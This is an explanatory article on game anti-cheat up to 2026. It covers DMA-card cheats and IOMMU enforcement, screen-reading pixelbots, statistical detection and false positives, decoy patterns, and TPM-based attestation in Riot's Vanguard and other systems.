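The repair is a firmware update, which a cheater who uses this flaw has every reason not to install. Riot therefore began blocking some players from Valorant until they updated, if their accounts or machines showed suspicious hardware behavior or unusual statistics. Al-Sharifi told players that a restriction did not necessarily mean Riot suspected them of cheating, because their computers might be configured too much like those of cheaters who had escaped detection. Riot was also considering whether to require the update for everyone ranked Ascendant or above,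 near the top of Valorant's ladder.

### The "paperweights" of May 2026

A firmware update closes the gap before Windows starts, but a card can still read the game if the IOMMU is off or grants it too much access. By June 2026, Riot had been imposing full IOMMU restrictions for about a year on high-ranked Valorant players it had caught using DMA cards. An update in May made the policy widely known.

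PC Gamer's *Riot taunts would-be hackers using physical hardware to cheat* (2026) quotes a 19 May post by an X account called ogisada, which reported that Vanguard had blocked most card firmware that posed as SATA or NVMe storage drives. Vanguard displayed an in-game warning that the computer had to restart with the IOMMU on. After that, the card no longer worked, even with the game closed or Vanguard uninstalled, and the "only fix" was to reinstall Windows.

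Two days later, Riot replied with a photo of a pile of cheating devices and the words "congrats to the owners of a brand new $6k paperweight". Many readers concluded that Vanguard was destroying computers. Insider Gaming's *Lastest Riot Vanguard Update Can Brick Your Hardware (If You’re a Cheater)* reported that the update allegedly altered system firmware. Notebookcheck quoted a claim that the update would "permanently break" most SATA and NVMe firmware.

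Riot answered on 22 May in a statement quoted at length in Sameteem's *Riot Games Says It 'Would Not and Cannot' Use Vanguard Anti-Cheat* (2026), a repost of an IGN report. Riot said the update enforced the IOMMU "on accounts identified as using Direct Memory Access (DMA) cheating devices", and that the devices in the photo were made for cheating and were not ordinary PC parts. Their owners could use them again by turning the IOMMU off, but could not then play Riot's games.

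This explains most of what ogisada described. The IOMMU is part of the computer, not Vanguard, so a card can remain blocked after the player closes the game or removes the anti-cheat. The claim that owners had to reinstall Windows also counts against the rumor of broken hardware, because reinstalling Windows cannot repair a damaged card. If it did get a card working again, it presumably did so by clearing a setting that had made Windows restrict the device.

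The claims about firmware are just as weak. Koskinas writes that Vanguard cannot change a motherboard's firmware settings, which is why players have to turn on the IOMMU themselves. PC Gamer also concluded that the update had changed only how the cards communicated with Windows. An early version of Notebookcheck's article said that owners could get back into their operating system only by removing the card or reinstalling, but a later version said instead that the card had lost access.

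Reports of crashes are more credible, and Riot did not deny them. Boukneter (2026), in *Riot responds to cheating claims about Vanguard blocking DMA devices*, explains that a card may keep trying to read protected memory after the IOMMU comes on, which can cause hardware faults or make the computer unstable. Some users reportedly reinstalled Windows as a result, according to Techlomedia (2026). The German network adapter caused the same kind of crash with no cheating involved. A "hardware fault" here is an error signal, not a broken part, but the term is easy to misread. The machine-translated English version of Mein-MMO's *Riot comments on the allegations that its anti-cheat could damage PCs* turned Riot's phrase into "hardware failures".

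Mein-MMO found comments from cheaters who said their hardware was damaged, and from others who said they had never cheated but still had problems with Vanguard. It could not confirm any of these claims. The available evidence supports Riot's denial of physical damage, but Riot's claim that the update affected only DMA users is harder to check because only Riot knows how it identified them. Notebookcheck pointed out that Vanguard had made mistakes before and argued that game companies should not disable customers' hardware.

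That objection has some merit, because the cards also stopped working outside Riot's games. Windows Central's *Congrats to the owners of a brand new $6k paperweight* (2026) reports that players disagreed about whether this went too far. But Riot used a standard protection that owners can reverse, and those who reversed it lost access to Riot's games.

### Fortnite requires the IOMMU in every tournament

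Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, requires the protection without waiting for a player to come under suspicion. On 19 February 2026, it extended its requirements for the IOMMU, Secure Boot and TPM to all Fortnite tournaments on PC. Epic's *New Fortnite Anti-Cheat PC Requirements and Latest Legal Action* says the IOMMU helps keep cheating hardware out of the game's memory. About 95% of Fortnite's PC players had a computer compatible with Windows 11, and Epic expected that most of those computers already met the requirements or could meet them without new hardware.

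Under Riot's policy, most honest players don't have to change their settings, but a cheater can use a DMA card until Riot notices something suspicious. Epic's policy applies from the first match of a tournament, but it burdens honest competitors with older computers. One player replied to the announcement that such players could not afford a new machine.

Epic's rule also relies on motherboard makers to fix the startup flaw. On a computer that still has the flaw, a card could place code in memory before Windows loads, even with the IOMMU switched on. To enforce the rule properly, Epic would have to check for the corrected firmware as well as the setting.

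Epic limits the requirements to tournaments so that people with older computers can keep playing ordinary matches. But a cheater can also leave the IOMMU off in those matches, so Easy Anti-Cheat has to find the card by other means.

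## Cheats that watch the screen and move the mouse, up to 2026

An IOMMU can stop a DMA card from accessing the game's memory, but the game still has to send its picture to the monitor. A pixelbot finds opponents in that picture and sends mouse or keyboard input to aim or fire at them. The game's developer can't withhold the picture from someone who needs it to play, just as the seller of an AI model can't withhold the answers that a customer might use to train a copy.

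### From a picture to a mouse movement

The simplest pixelbots, known as colorbots, look for a colour. Valorant, for example, draws a bright outline around opponents to make them easier to see, and a short program can check the pixels near the crosshair for that colour. More capable pixelbots use an object detector, a neural network that finds certain kinds of objects in an image and draws a box around each one. *Detecting Aimbot Cheaters in MOGs* (Shaikh, Ni and Dacier, 2026) describes how cheat makers adapt a detector to a game by recording footage, marking the opponents in it and training the network on the marked images. Most cheaters download or buy a detector that has already been trained.

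Suppose the runner from the earlier example comes around the corner, and the defender is using a pixelbot. The screen is 1,920 pixels wide, and the detector draws a box around the runner, centred on pixel 1,260. The crosshair is always in the middle, at pixel 960, so the runner is 300 pixels to its right. The pixelbot converts that distance into a mouse movement, sends it and clicks. If the whole process takes 50 milliseconds, the runner moves 25 centimetres in that time. The runner would cover more than a metre before a human with a reaction time of 247 milliseconds reacted.

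A triggerbot leaves the aiming to the player and fires when an opponent is under the crosshair. Koskinas considers pixelbots, including triggerbots, extremely effective in Valorant, where a player dies after very few hits.

A pixelbot can detect only what the game has drawn. It gives the defender no warning while the runner is still behind the wall, whereas a wallhack in a game without a fog of war would give four seconds. This limit also makes pixelbots harder to catch. *Shoot the Honey, Cloak the Player* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that they lack two of the clearest signs of a cheat that reads memory, which are firing before an opponent appears and following one through a wall.

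### Inside the computer or beside it

A pixelbot can run on the gaming computer or on separate hardware, and an anti-cheat has a much better chance of finding it on the gaming computer.

| | On the gaming computer | On separate hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the picture | A program captures the screen, much as recording software does. | A capture device receives a copy of the signal for the monitor. |
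| Finding the target | The same program does it. | A second computer does it. |
| Sending the input | The program sends mouse movements through Windows or a driver. | A microcontroller, a small programmable chip, plugs into a USB port and poses as a mouse. |
| What an anti-cheat can look for | The program, its screen capture and its artificial input | A display and a mouse |

An anti-cheat can search for a pixelbot running on the gaming computer as it would for any other program, and some anti-cheats prevent programs from capturing the screen. Shaikh and colleagues call pixelbots "completely undetectable" by commercial kernel anti-cheats, which is too strong for pixelbots that run on that computer. Koskinas writes that colorbots are the favourite of people who ask an AI tool for a Valorant cheat. Riot bans so many colorbot users that he leaves them out of his chart of bans.

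The claim is much closer to the truth for separate hardware. Memory integrity, driver blocklists and Secure Boot don't affect this cheat, because it runs no code in the kernel and doesn't change the software that starts Windows. The IOMMU has nothing to block, because the capture device receives the picture from the display output and never requests data from memory. A computer can therefore pass all of these checks with a pixelbot attached.

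Cloud gaming runs the game in a data centre and sends the player only video. This rules out cheats that read the game's memory, but Wang and colleagues note that pixelbots still work.

The gaming computer communicates directly with only one part of the cheat, the microcontroller. An anti-cheat can check which manufacturer and model a USB device reports, but a microcontroller can copy those details from a common mouse, much as DMA cards copy them from network adapters. The anti-cheat may detect a poor copy. Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2022) expected in *GAN-Aimbots* that a good copy would leave only the player's behaviour as evidence.

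### Controller adapters

Some devices improve a player's aim without analysing the screen image. An adapter such as the Cronus Zen sits between a game controller and the console or PC and runs small scripts that change the player's input. One script might pull the aim down at the same rate as a certain gun kicks upwards. The adapter can't detect where opponents are, but many shooters gently steer a controller's aim towards nearby opponents because thumbsticks are imprecise, and scripts can exploit this aim assist. Another adapter, the XIM, lets people play with a mouse and still receive aim assist.

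EA, the publisher of Battlefield, names the XIM, Cronus Zen, Strikepack and Titan Two as devices that provide a competitive advantage and are designed to avoid detection. Its list of unfair equipment also includes monitors that track characters on the screen or cancel the blinding effect of a flashbang. A monitor that tracks characters finds targets as a pixelbot does, but the player still has to aim.

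In September 2026, EA reported in *Raising the Bar* (2026) that it had raised concerns with Collective Minds, which makes the Cronus Zen and Strike Pack, about tools for cheating in several EA games. EA said that scripts and other content related to those games then disappeared from the devices' public sites and Discord server. Kicevski (2026), in *Battlefield 6 Anticheat Push Gets EA Cheat Content Removed From Cronus Zen*, notes that EA did not list the scripts. Their removal makes them harder to find, but it presumably doesn't affect copies that players had already downloaded or could share elsewhere.

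EA has also updated its anti-cheat several times to block malicious input devices and software that generates artificial input. It can't block every unfamiliar device, because some players with disabilities need special equipment. EA says each new detection has to avoid interfering with accessibility tools.

### What aim and timing reveal

The server receives every movement and shot, whatever produced it, and can examine it. The system by Zhang and colleagues uses the player's view angles at each tick to calculate how fast the aim is moving, how quickly that speed is changing and how sharply the aim turns. A crude aimbot moves straight to the target and stays on it, while people tend to overshoot and correct.

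Kanervisto and colleagues found that players' average vertical mouse movement was almost twice as large with simple aimbots as without them. People normally move a mouse up and down less than sideways because it is more awkward.

These measurements are of little use against a triggerbot, because the player does the aiming. A detector has to rely on timing instead, such as the delay between an opponent coming under the crosshair and the shot. A simple triggerbot fires sooner than a person could react, and after nearly the same delay each time. Alangari and Alharbi cite a study of Counter-Strike: Global Offensive in which a neural network analysed players' mouse and keyboard input and recognised triggerbots with 99.2% accuracy and aimbots with 98.9%. Accuracy combines correct decisions about cheaters and honest players, so these figures alone don't show how often the network would accuse an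 honest player.

### AntiCheatPT

Loo, Lužkov and Burelli (2025) collected 795 Counter-Strike 2 matches through a public match-sharing site for their detector, *AntiCheatPT*. In 317 of those matches, Valve's anti-cheat had banned at least one player.

In a sample from those matches, 92.6% of the banned players were cheaters, but the bans covered only 24.7% of the cheaters the researchers could identify. Because the bans missed so many cheaters, the researchers reviewed all 317 matches by hand and labelled a player a cheater only if the evidence left no reasonable doubt. This standard protects honest players from a false label, but it probably also left some careful cheaters labelled as honest.

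The detector evaluates each kill separately, using a four-second window of 256 ticks, 224 before the kill and 32 after it. Each tick consists of 44 numbers describing the attacker, the victim, the weapon and the map. They include the noise the victim makes, because a player who hears footsteps can hit someone through smoke or a thin wall without cheating. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind AI chatbots, processes the whole window and estimates the probability that the attacker was cheating. The threshold for a flag is 70%.

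The detector classified 89.17% of the test kills correctly, but a detector that never flagged anyone would have scored 82%, because honest players made 10,435 of the 12,675 kills. The tested detector flagged 63.13% of the cheaters' kills and 3.22% of the honest players' kills.

Loo and colleagues conclude that a server-side system can detect cheats that use separate hardware. That is true in principle, but their data don't test it because the labels don't record which cheat each player used. Many of the cheaters may have used wallhacks, which can be detected in ways that a pixelbot cannot.

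### When few players cheat

Cheaters made roughly a fifth of the kills in the test data, and 85% of the detector's flags were correct. That percentage falls when fewer players cheat, as it does for the system by Zhang and colleagues.

If cheaters make 1% of all kills, they make 100 out of every 10,000, and the detector flags 63 of those. Honest players make the other 9,900, and the detector flags 3.22% of them, or 319. About five in six of the 382 flags are therefore wrong.

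If a single flagged kill led to a ban, an honest player who made 20 kills in a match would have a 48% chance of being banned, assuming the errors are independent.

Published error rates can also be misleading. Zhang and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 4.1%, but their scores are averages over cheaters and honest players, weighted by group size. The 4.1% is one minus the average precision, not the share of honest players flagged. The other scores and the number of players in the data imply that, in the same test, the system caught more than 90% of cheaters but flagged between 9% and 10% of honest players. In a check of 10,000 players, 100 of them cheaters, it would flag more than 900 honest players, not the 406 that a 4.1% rate suggests.

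EA reports a false-positive rate below 1% but does not define it. If fewer than 1% of its bans are mistaken, that is a good result. If the figure instead means that fewer than 1% of honest players are banned by mistake, up to about 571,000 of the 57.1 million players EA protects could be wrongly banned. EA says it could ban more cheaters, and sooner, if it accepted more mistakes.

### Repeated observation and combined evidence

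Developers can reduce these errors by judging several kills instead of one, as Loo and colleagues recommend. If a company flagged only players with at least 6 suspicious kills out of 20, and each kill were an independent test, it would flag more than 99.9% of cheaters but only about 3 in 100,000 honest players. Among 10,000 players, 100 of them cheaters, it would catch practically all the cheaters and probably accuse nobody else.

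In practice, the errors are not independent. An honest player with an unusual style or exceptional skill may look suspicious for the same reason in every match. Suppose 1 honest player in 200 has a style that the detector flags in half of their kills. About 50 of the 9,900 honest players would have such a style, and nearly all of them would reach six flags. A third of the accused would be innocent, and watching them for longer would only make the company more confident that they were cheating. Cheaters can also lower their flag count by switching the cheat on only when they are losing.

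Longer observation still makes detection much more accurate. Alangari and Alharbi describe earlier work on programs that play Quake-style shooters by themselves, where detectors exceeded 95% accuracy after at least 200 seconds of movement and made fewer errors as observation time increased.

Companies can also combine behaviour with other evidence, or penalise it more mildly. Koskinas says that Riot's server-side detection in Valorant mostly removes people who cheat blatantly. Riot requires other suspicious accounts to meet hardware requirements like those it uses against DMA cards, so an honest player under suspicion has to change some settings but keeps the account. These requirements don't stop a pixelbot on separate hardware, but Koskinas says most cheaters abandon the account instead of meeting them.

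### Imitating a human hand

Cheaters can respond by making the cheat move the mouse like a person. Basic versions smooth the movement and add a delay before each shot. Even with a delay of 150 milliseconds, a triggerbot is still much faster than most people. *Aim Low, Shoot High* (2020) covers aimbots that evade detectors by mimicking users.

Kanervisto and colleagues tested a more ambitious version in the shooter Doom, using an aimbot trained on recordings of human players. It raised players' accuracy from 31% to 43%, about as much as a cautious ordinary aimbot did. They then trained a neural network to detect aimbots from the mouse movement around each shot, and adjusted it so that the share of cheating it missed equalled the share of honest shots it wrongly flagged. Both error rates were 13% to 15% for a strong ordinary aimbot. For the aimbot trained on human play, they were about 40%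 when the detector had not been trained on it, compared with 50% for guessing. Training the detector on that exact aimbot reduced them to between 26% and 28%. If 1% of players cheated, even this detector was hardly better than flagging nobody.

Human judges did not do much better. Experienced reviewers watching 30-second clips were certain of cheating in 51% of clips with the strong ordinary aimbot, but only 11% of clips with the imitator. They also accused honest players in 4% of clips. The experiment had only six judges in all, and the players fought computer-controlled opponents.

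The detector could easily identify ordinary aimbots from fewer than ten shots. Its errors for the imitator also fell towards zero as the number of shots grew, but never reliably reached zero. However, the detector was trained on that same aimbot, so the company would first need a copy of the cheat.

Behavioural detection also protects matches from the most extreme cheating, even when it catches nobody, because a cheat that has to pass for human can't be much better than the best humans. It does little for an average player whose opponent is also average but uses a cheat to aim like a professional.

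Cheats may also start to move the mouse with the player's own hand. Wang and colleagues cite a prototype that stimulates the player's muscles with electricity, so the input comes from a real mouse instead of a microcontroller imitating one.

### Decoys that only a machine notices

In June 2026, two research groups proposed that a game show pixelbots a false target instead of waiting for them to move suspiciously. Object detectors respond to patterns that mean nothing to people, so a picture of a brick wall can contain a pattern that a detector mistakes for an opponent. An honest player has no reason to aim at the wall.

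Wang and colleagues put 16 such decoys on the walls of a small Counter-Strike 2 map. Twenty people each played one match honestly and one with a pixelbot. The researchers compared the players' view directions with the decoys' positions and classified all 40 matches correctly. The system by Zhang and colleagues detected cheating in only 3 of the 20 pixelbot matches, although it failed to process 5 of them. Wang and colleagues also designed a second kind of pattern for the characters' bodies, which hid the characters from the detector in 85% of test images.

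The paper's estimate of how often honest players would be wrongly flagged is far too low. It puts the rate at about 1 in 54,000 per match if three suspicious encounters with decoys are enough for a flag. But the calculation allows each player only three encounters, while the honest players in the experiment had about 15. With 15 encounters, the paper's formula gives about 1 in 150. The true rate may be lower, because the error rate for a single encounter was lower in the live matches than in the data behind the estimate, but 20 honest matches are too few to establish this.

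Shaikh and colleagues found decoys inside the game world unreliable because distance and lighting altered their patterns, so they drew small patches directly over the picture instead. When the researchers could design the patches against the pixelbot's own detector, most sizes fooled it more than 90% of the time. With a different detector, larger patches worked 60% to 90% of the time. They also tried the method on Fortnite. If the cheat fires by itself, the player repeatedly shoots at nothing, which the server can detect. If it only aims, the game can fill the screen with patches and make the cheat unusable.

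Both methods work best against a detector that the company has already obtained. The wall decoys fooled the detector used in the main tests 97% of the time, but a larger detector from the same family only 59%. Decoys made for a detector would probably not fool a colorbot, which looks only for a colour.

A cheat maker can also train a detector to ignore the decoys. Wang and colleagues try to prevent this by choosing different decoys for each match and deleting them from the player's computer afterwards. But to work, a decoy has to appear on the screen, where a capture device can record it. The cheat maker would then have to collect examples and retrain the detector, while the company needs about 12 seconds to generate another decoy.

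## 2021 to June 2026: making Windows prove what it has loaded

Vanguard's driver had to start with Windows and run continuously to keep cheats out of the kernel. The alternative is for the computer to record the software it loads, in a form its owner can't alter, and for the game company to check that record before a match. This became practical in stages, as game companies made players turn on security features that newer PCs already had.

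### Games that require a TPM and Secure Boot

In 2021, when Microsoft released Windows 11, Riot began requiring Valorant players on the new system to have a TPM 2.0 chip and Secure Boot, both of which Windows 11 officially requires. *Valorant could use TPM for anti-cheat* notes that the rule did not apply to Windows 10, so players without these features could keep playing there.

Cheaters could also stay on Windows 10. In June 2026, Koskinas published a chart showing the share of players on each version of Windows that Riot had caught cheating in the previous 90 days. The share was higher on older versions. He says cheaters downgrade deliberately. Windows 10 lacks some functions that Vanguard uses to examine what drivers are doing, and it has become easier to attack since Microsoft ended support for it.

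Other publishers followed in 2025. Battlefield 6 won't run unless Secure Boot is properly enabled, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft's updated anti-cheating measures go far beyond Secure Boot*. Activision, the publisher of Call of Duty, introduced its checks in Black Ops 6. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard, says this let Activision test them in a live game before Black Ops 7 came out. Console & PC Gaming reports that Activision then announced both requirements for the Black Ops 7 beta.

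| Date | Game | Requirement on PC |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Valorant | TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot, on Windows 11 only |
| May 2024 | League of Legends | TPM 2.0, on Windows 11 only |
| 2025 | Battlefield 6 | Secure Boot |
| 2025 | Call of Duty: Black Ops 7 | TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot |
| February 2026 | Fortnite, all tournaments | TPM, Secure Boot and IOMMU |

Such a requirement achieves little if the game relies on Windows to report whether the features are on, because a cheat in the kernel can fake that report.

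Remote attestation avoids this problem by having the computer send a server a signed record of what it has loaded. Anti-cheat companies were using it on Windows 11 by November 2025, according to Xbox Wire's *Building a Trusted Gaming Future* (2025), a post from Microsoft's games division. In *Microsoft's new gaming anti-cheat could ping your PC to the cloud*, Sims lists it among the measures in Black Ops 7 and warns that it could raise privacy concerns.

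### Secure Boot

Secure Boot protects the step where the firmware starts the Windows boot manager, the program that begins loading the kernel. The motherboard's manufacturer stores a set of public keys in the firmware. At startup, the firmware checks the boot manager's signature against these keys and runs the boot manager only if the signature is valid.

This stops the $300 bootkits that buyers start from a USB stick. Altering the boot manager invalidates Microsoft's signature, and the cheat maker can't produce a new one without Microsoft's private key.

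A cheater who owns the PC can still switch Secure Boot off in the firmware settings, and on most PCs can also add a new key to the ones Secure Boot accepts. A cheat maker can look for a flawed boot program with a valid signature, just as others look for flawed drivers.

Secure Boot also gives a remote server no evidence of which programs ran. It only blocks each program or lets it run.

### Measured boot

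The TPM provides this evidence. It is a small processor for cryptography, either on a separate chip or built into the computer's main processor. It creates and stores keys that Windows can use but not read. It also has a set of registers that each hold one hash.

The registers that record startup return to a fixed value, usually zero, when the computer is switched on. After that, software can't write a value of its choice into them. It can only "extend" a register by giving the TPM the hash of another component, and the TPM then calculates:

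**new register value = hash(old register value followed by the hash of the next component)**

During measured boot, each program hashes the next one and extends a register with the result before starting it. The firmware does this for the boot manager, which does it for the kernel and the drivers that load during startup. An altered boot manager could give false hashes for everything that loads after it, but the firmware has already recorded the boot manager's own hash, and nothing can remove that until the computer restarts.

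A toy version with two-digit hashes shows how the formula works. The hash of a number is its remainder after division by 97. The computer loads a keyboard driver whose hash is 30, a flawed driver whose hash is 61 and a graphics driver whose hash is 45. The register starts at 00.

| Drivers, in order of loading | First step | Second step | Third step | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard, flawed, graphics | 0030 → 30 | 3061 → 54 | 5445 → 13 | 13 |
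| Keyboard, graphics | 0030 → 30 | 3045 → 38 | (none) | 38 |
| Keyboard, graphics, flawed | 0030 → 30 | 3045 → 38 | 3861 → 78 | 78 |

In the second step of the first row, for example, the register holds 30 and the flawed driver's value is 61. Writing 61 after 30 gives 3061, and dividing that by 97 leaves a remainder of 54.

The final value doesn't reveal which drivers produced it, so Windows also logs their names and hashes in an ordinary file, which a cheat can edit. If the computer loaded the drivers in the first row, the register contains 13. If a cheater deletes the flawed driver from the log, repeating the calculation from the log gives 38, and if he moves it to the end, the result is 78. Anyone who repeats the calculation will notice that the result doesn't match the register.

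With the toy hash, the cheater could repair the log by inventing a harmless-looking third driver with a hash of 93, since 3893 divided by 97 leaves a remainder of 13. The toy hash has only 97 possible values, so a suitable number is easy to find. The hash that modern TPMs commonly use has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values, and nobody has published a practical way to find an entry that produces a chosen value.

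### What the server checks

A cheat could still send the server a log and a matching register value copied from a clean computer. To prevent this, the TPM signs the value. A typical exchange has six steps:

1. The server sends the computer a nonce, a random number that it has not used before.
2. The TPM signs the nonce and its register values with a key that never leaves the chip.
3. The computer sends the signed values to the server, along with the log.
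4. The server checks that the signature is valid and comes from a genuine TPM. The chip's manufacturer issues a certificate for a key that it installs at the factory, and the server can link the signing key to that certificate.
5. The server checks the nonce. If the cheater has sent a report saved from a clean startup the day before, it contains the wrong number.
6. The server repeats the calculation from the log, compares the result with the signed register values and then applies its own rules to the entries.

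The rules are essential because measured boot records a bootkit just as it records the genuine boot manager. Microsoft's *Policy version 1.2*, part of the documentation for its attestation service, includes an example rule that checks whether an antivirus driver loaded early enough to inspect other drivers. SOTI's *Security Parameters*, a help page for software that manages companies' devices, lists more settings that a server can check. Secure Boot should be on, while kernel debugging and test signing (which allows unsigned drivers to load) should be off.

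Computers that haven't been tampered with can fail these checks. *PCR0 Measured Boot mismatch on Windows 11* (Aylinka123, 2026) describes an MSI laptop with a measurement mismatch even though its TPM and Secure Boot were on. The owner had installed the latest firmware and also tried an older version. An outside service that relied on attestation had revealed the problem. Microsoft has a tool that tests for such faults each time a computer starts. It checks that the TPM responds, that the boot logs are valid and match the registers, and that the certificate for the factory key is available.

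### Drivers that load after startup

Measured boot covers only the drivers that Windows loads during startup, so it misses a flawed driver that a cheater loads afterwards, before starting the game.

Microsoft's *Introducing Windows Defender System Guard runtime attestation* (2018) describes a component that runs outside the Windows kernel, checks a running computer for signs of tampering, and signs a report of the results. It lists anti-cheat as one use. The kernel looks up values in its own memory to determine whether a program is protected from other programs. A malicious driver can change those values, but it is harder to hide the tampering from a component the driver can't reach.

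Windows 11 version 25H2 introduced the Runtime Driver Attestation Report. It applies measured boot's formula to drivers that load after startup, extending a TPM register with each driver's hash. Koskinas says Riot worked directly with Microsoft's Xbox security team on the Windows improvements that made on-demand mode possible.

According to Microsoft's developer documentation, *GetRuntimeAttestationReport*, an ordinary user-mode program such as a game requests the report by supplying a 32-byte nonce. The report contains a list of loaded drivers, information about the checks on kernel code, and a signature from the Secure Kernel, a small second kernel that a hypervisor isolates from the main one. The game company can verify the report on its own server. Microsoft tells developers to request new reports regularly during play, since another driver could load at any time.

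With this feature, Vanguard can stay off until 18:10. When the cheater loads the flawed driver at 18:05, Windows adds the driver's hash to the register. The hash stays there after the cheater unloads the driver a minute later. If the cheat erases the driver's entry from the log, the log no longer matches the register. Vanguard requests the report when the game starts, finds the flawed driver and can keep the player out of the match.

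The server must also confirm that the signature came from the Secure Kernel. In the 2018 design, which Microsoft explains step by step, the measured boot log contains the key for checking that signature. The server first verifies the log using the TPM's signature. It then checks that the hypervisor and the Secure Kernel are Microsoft's own and have secure settings, and only after that uses the key to verify the runtime report. The newer report presumably depends on a similar chain.

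Koskinas says the report lists only each driver's name and hash, with no personal information. A list of drivers still reveals something about a person's hardware and software, but BattlEye and Easy Anti-Cheat were already collecting such lists with their own drivers.

### A second kernel that Windows cannot reach

If the main Windows kernel produced the report, a cheat that controlled the kernel could falsify it. Virtualization-based security (VBS) prevents this by running Microsoft's hypervisor beneath Windows. The hypervisor sets aside memory for the Secure Kernel and keeps the rest of Windows, including the main kernel, out of it. *Analysis of Windows Secure Kernel security bugs* (Jagt, 2025) explains that this boundary limits the damage an attacker can do even after taking over the main kernel.

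Memory integrity, which depends on VBS, allows only verified code to run in the main kernel. The Secure Kernel checks the code, and the hypervisor lets the processor run kernel code only from memory that has passed this check. In a vulnerable-driver attack, the flawed driver may still be able to write a cheat into kernel memory, but the processor won't run it.

This protection works even if nobody knows about the driver's flaw, but it only stops new code. A wallhack could use a driver like Genshin Impact's to read the other players' positions without putting any code of its own in the kernel. An attack can also work by changing data. Microsoft describes a malicious driver that gave a program more privileges by swapping the program's token, the Windows record of what it may do. An anti-cheat therefore still needs to know which drivers have loaded.

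Windows also rejects more drivers than it used to. Turning on VBS activates Microsoft's blocklist of flawed drivers. Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy* says that since the April 2026 security update, Windows no longer trusts by default drivers signed under an expired programme that let companies use their own certificates. These probably include many of the old drivers with stolen certificates that Vanguard had been blocking on its own.

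### Vanguard starts with the game

On 24 June 2026, Riot made it optional for Vanguard's driver to start with Windows. In the new on-demand mode, the driver runs only while a Riot game is open. To use this mode, the computer has to meet six conditions, which Riot calls Vanguard Pre-Check.

| Condition | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Windows 11, version 25H2 or later | Produces the driver report |
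| TPM 2.0 | Holds the record of loaded software and signs it |
| Secure Boot | Blocks altered boot managers |
| IOMMU | Limits the memory that attached devices can read |
| Virtualization-based security | Isolates the Secure Kernel and turns on Microsoft's driver blocklist |
| Memory integrity | Keeps unapproved code from running in the kernel |

Microsoft sets almost the same conditions for the driver report, which is valid only if these security features are on and test signing and debugging are off. Riot could hardly have offered the mode with fewer conditions. With Secure Boot off, for example, a bootkit could change Windows before Windows recorded its first driver.

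About 34% of Riot's weekly players already met all six conditions, and about 3% lacked the necessary hardware. The remaining 63% or so could qualify by updating Windows or changing their settings. The share who qualified was growing by one to two percentage points a month. At that rate it would reach half between February and October 2027, although Koskinas expects the growth to level off eventually.

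Many of the players who most wanted Vanguard off their computers may not accept the offer. Tom's Hardware's *Riot Vanguard finally drops its controversial always-on requirement for anti-cheat* (2026) reports that VBS and memory integrity slightly reduce a game's frame rate, so many players leave them off. Microsoft's blocklist can also disable the drivers of older accessories, much as Vanguard disabled people's keyboard lights in 2020. Most of the other settings are in the firmware menus, which Koskinas describes as "ranging anywhere from intimidating to incomprehensible".

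On-demand mode addresses the main complaint of April 2020, that the driver kept running when nobody was playing. It also gives an attacker less time to exploit any flaw in the driver. During a match, the driver still runs in the kernel and can do as much as before.

Riot benefits because these players' computers become harder to cheat on. Koskinas expects each additional percentage point of secure machines to free some of the anti-cheat team's resources for work against pixelbots. Cheaters are unlikely to choose on-demand mode because it requires the protections that most kernel cheats need turned off. Vanguard still starts with Windows on their computers.

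Riot plans to keep the checks optional for most players but require them for people at the highest ranks, in the most competitive parts of the games or on the most unusual devices. It already requires some of them for accounts that look suspicious.

### Bans on the TPM's factory key

The TPM also helps a company recognise a computer it has banned. Older hardware bans rely on identifiers such as disk and motherboard serial numbers. An anti-cheat usually gets these numbers through Windows, so a cheat in the kernel can replace them with fake ones.

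The factory key, or endorsement key, is much harder to imitate. It has a public half, which anyone may see, and a private half, which stays in the TPM. A server can encrypt a random number with the public half and ask the computer to return it. Only the TPM with the matching private half can decrypt the number, so copying another computer's public half doesn't help a cheater.

A cheater can still replace the TPM. Koskinas says a separate chip costs about $5, takes ten minutes to change and often isn't soldered to the motherboard. He thinks getting around a hardware ban "should cost more than $5". Riot therefore accepts separate chips for on-demand mode but requires accounts it has restricted to use a TPM built into the processor. A cheater with a restricted account would have to buy a new processor to escape a ban.

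The same method can lock out the processor's next owner. In October 2026, a German player said they could no longer play Valorant after buying a used AMD Ryzen 7 5800X3D through Kleinanzeigen, a classified ads site. Kotzer (2026) quotes the buyer's Reddit post in *Valorant Player Banned Due To Previous CPU Owner’s Cheating Ways*. According to the buyer, Riot's support staff replied that they had banned the processor on 12 August because its previous owner had apparently cheated.

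The buyer also said that Riot had blacklisted the computer's other parts, including the motherboard, so replacing the processor would not help. Slashdot's *Used Processor Leads To Game Ban* (2026) repeats a report from the German site heise online that the ban covered all of Riot's PC games and that support staff would not lift it manually.

Koskinas disputed much of this, according to TechSpot's *A Riot ban followed a used Ryzen CPU to its new owner*. He said that one banned part does not lead Vanguard to ban the whole computer, and that each hardware ban applies to a single game. In Valorant, hardware bans last at most four months, and support staff can review them and tell players how much time remains. Riot could not find the buyer's support request. If the ban began on 12 August, it would end by 12 December.

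Without the correspondence, outsiders can't tell whether Riot's staff gave the buyer wrong information or the buyer misunderstood them. The central claim is still plausible, because a ban on the key in the processor's built-in TPM would still apply if the processor were moved to another computer. Riot hasn't explained how it identified the processor.

Riot says it has encountered fewer than a dozen such cases, but some buyers may have returned the processor or stopped playing without contacting Riot. Kotzer notes that high-performance parts have become scarce and expensive, which could push more players towards used ones.

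The four-month limit is a reasonable compromise. It lets a patient cheater return without buying anything, but it prevents a used processor from being banned permanently. Riot makes a similar allowance for internet cafés, where many people share each computer. It recognises groups of café computers and bans their hardware only when several users cheat repeatedly.

### What a valid report leaves out

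A valid driver report lists the drivers a computer has loaded, but the server has to know which are dangerous. *Unveiling BYOVD Threats* (Monzani, Parata and Oliveri, 2025) analysed how malware behaves in the kernel and found flawed drivers not previously known as tools for attack. One was an old driver signed by Microsoft, which attackers could use to disable Windows' checks on kernel code and then load unsigned code. A server could not have identified this driver as dangerous from a report until somebody discovered the flaw.

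The driver's hash doesn't help here because it identifies the file, which is the same whether a keyboard utility or a cheat is using it. After a flaw becomes public, a company that keeps old reports could search them for players who had loaded that driver. But it would still have to separate the cheaters from people who had loaded it only because they owned the keyboard.

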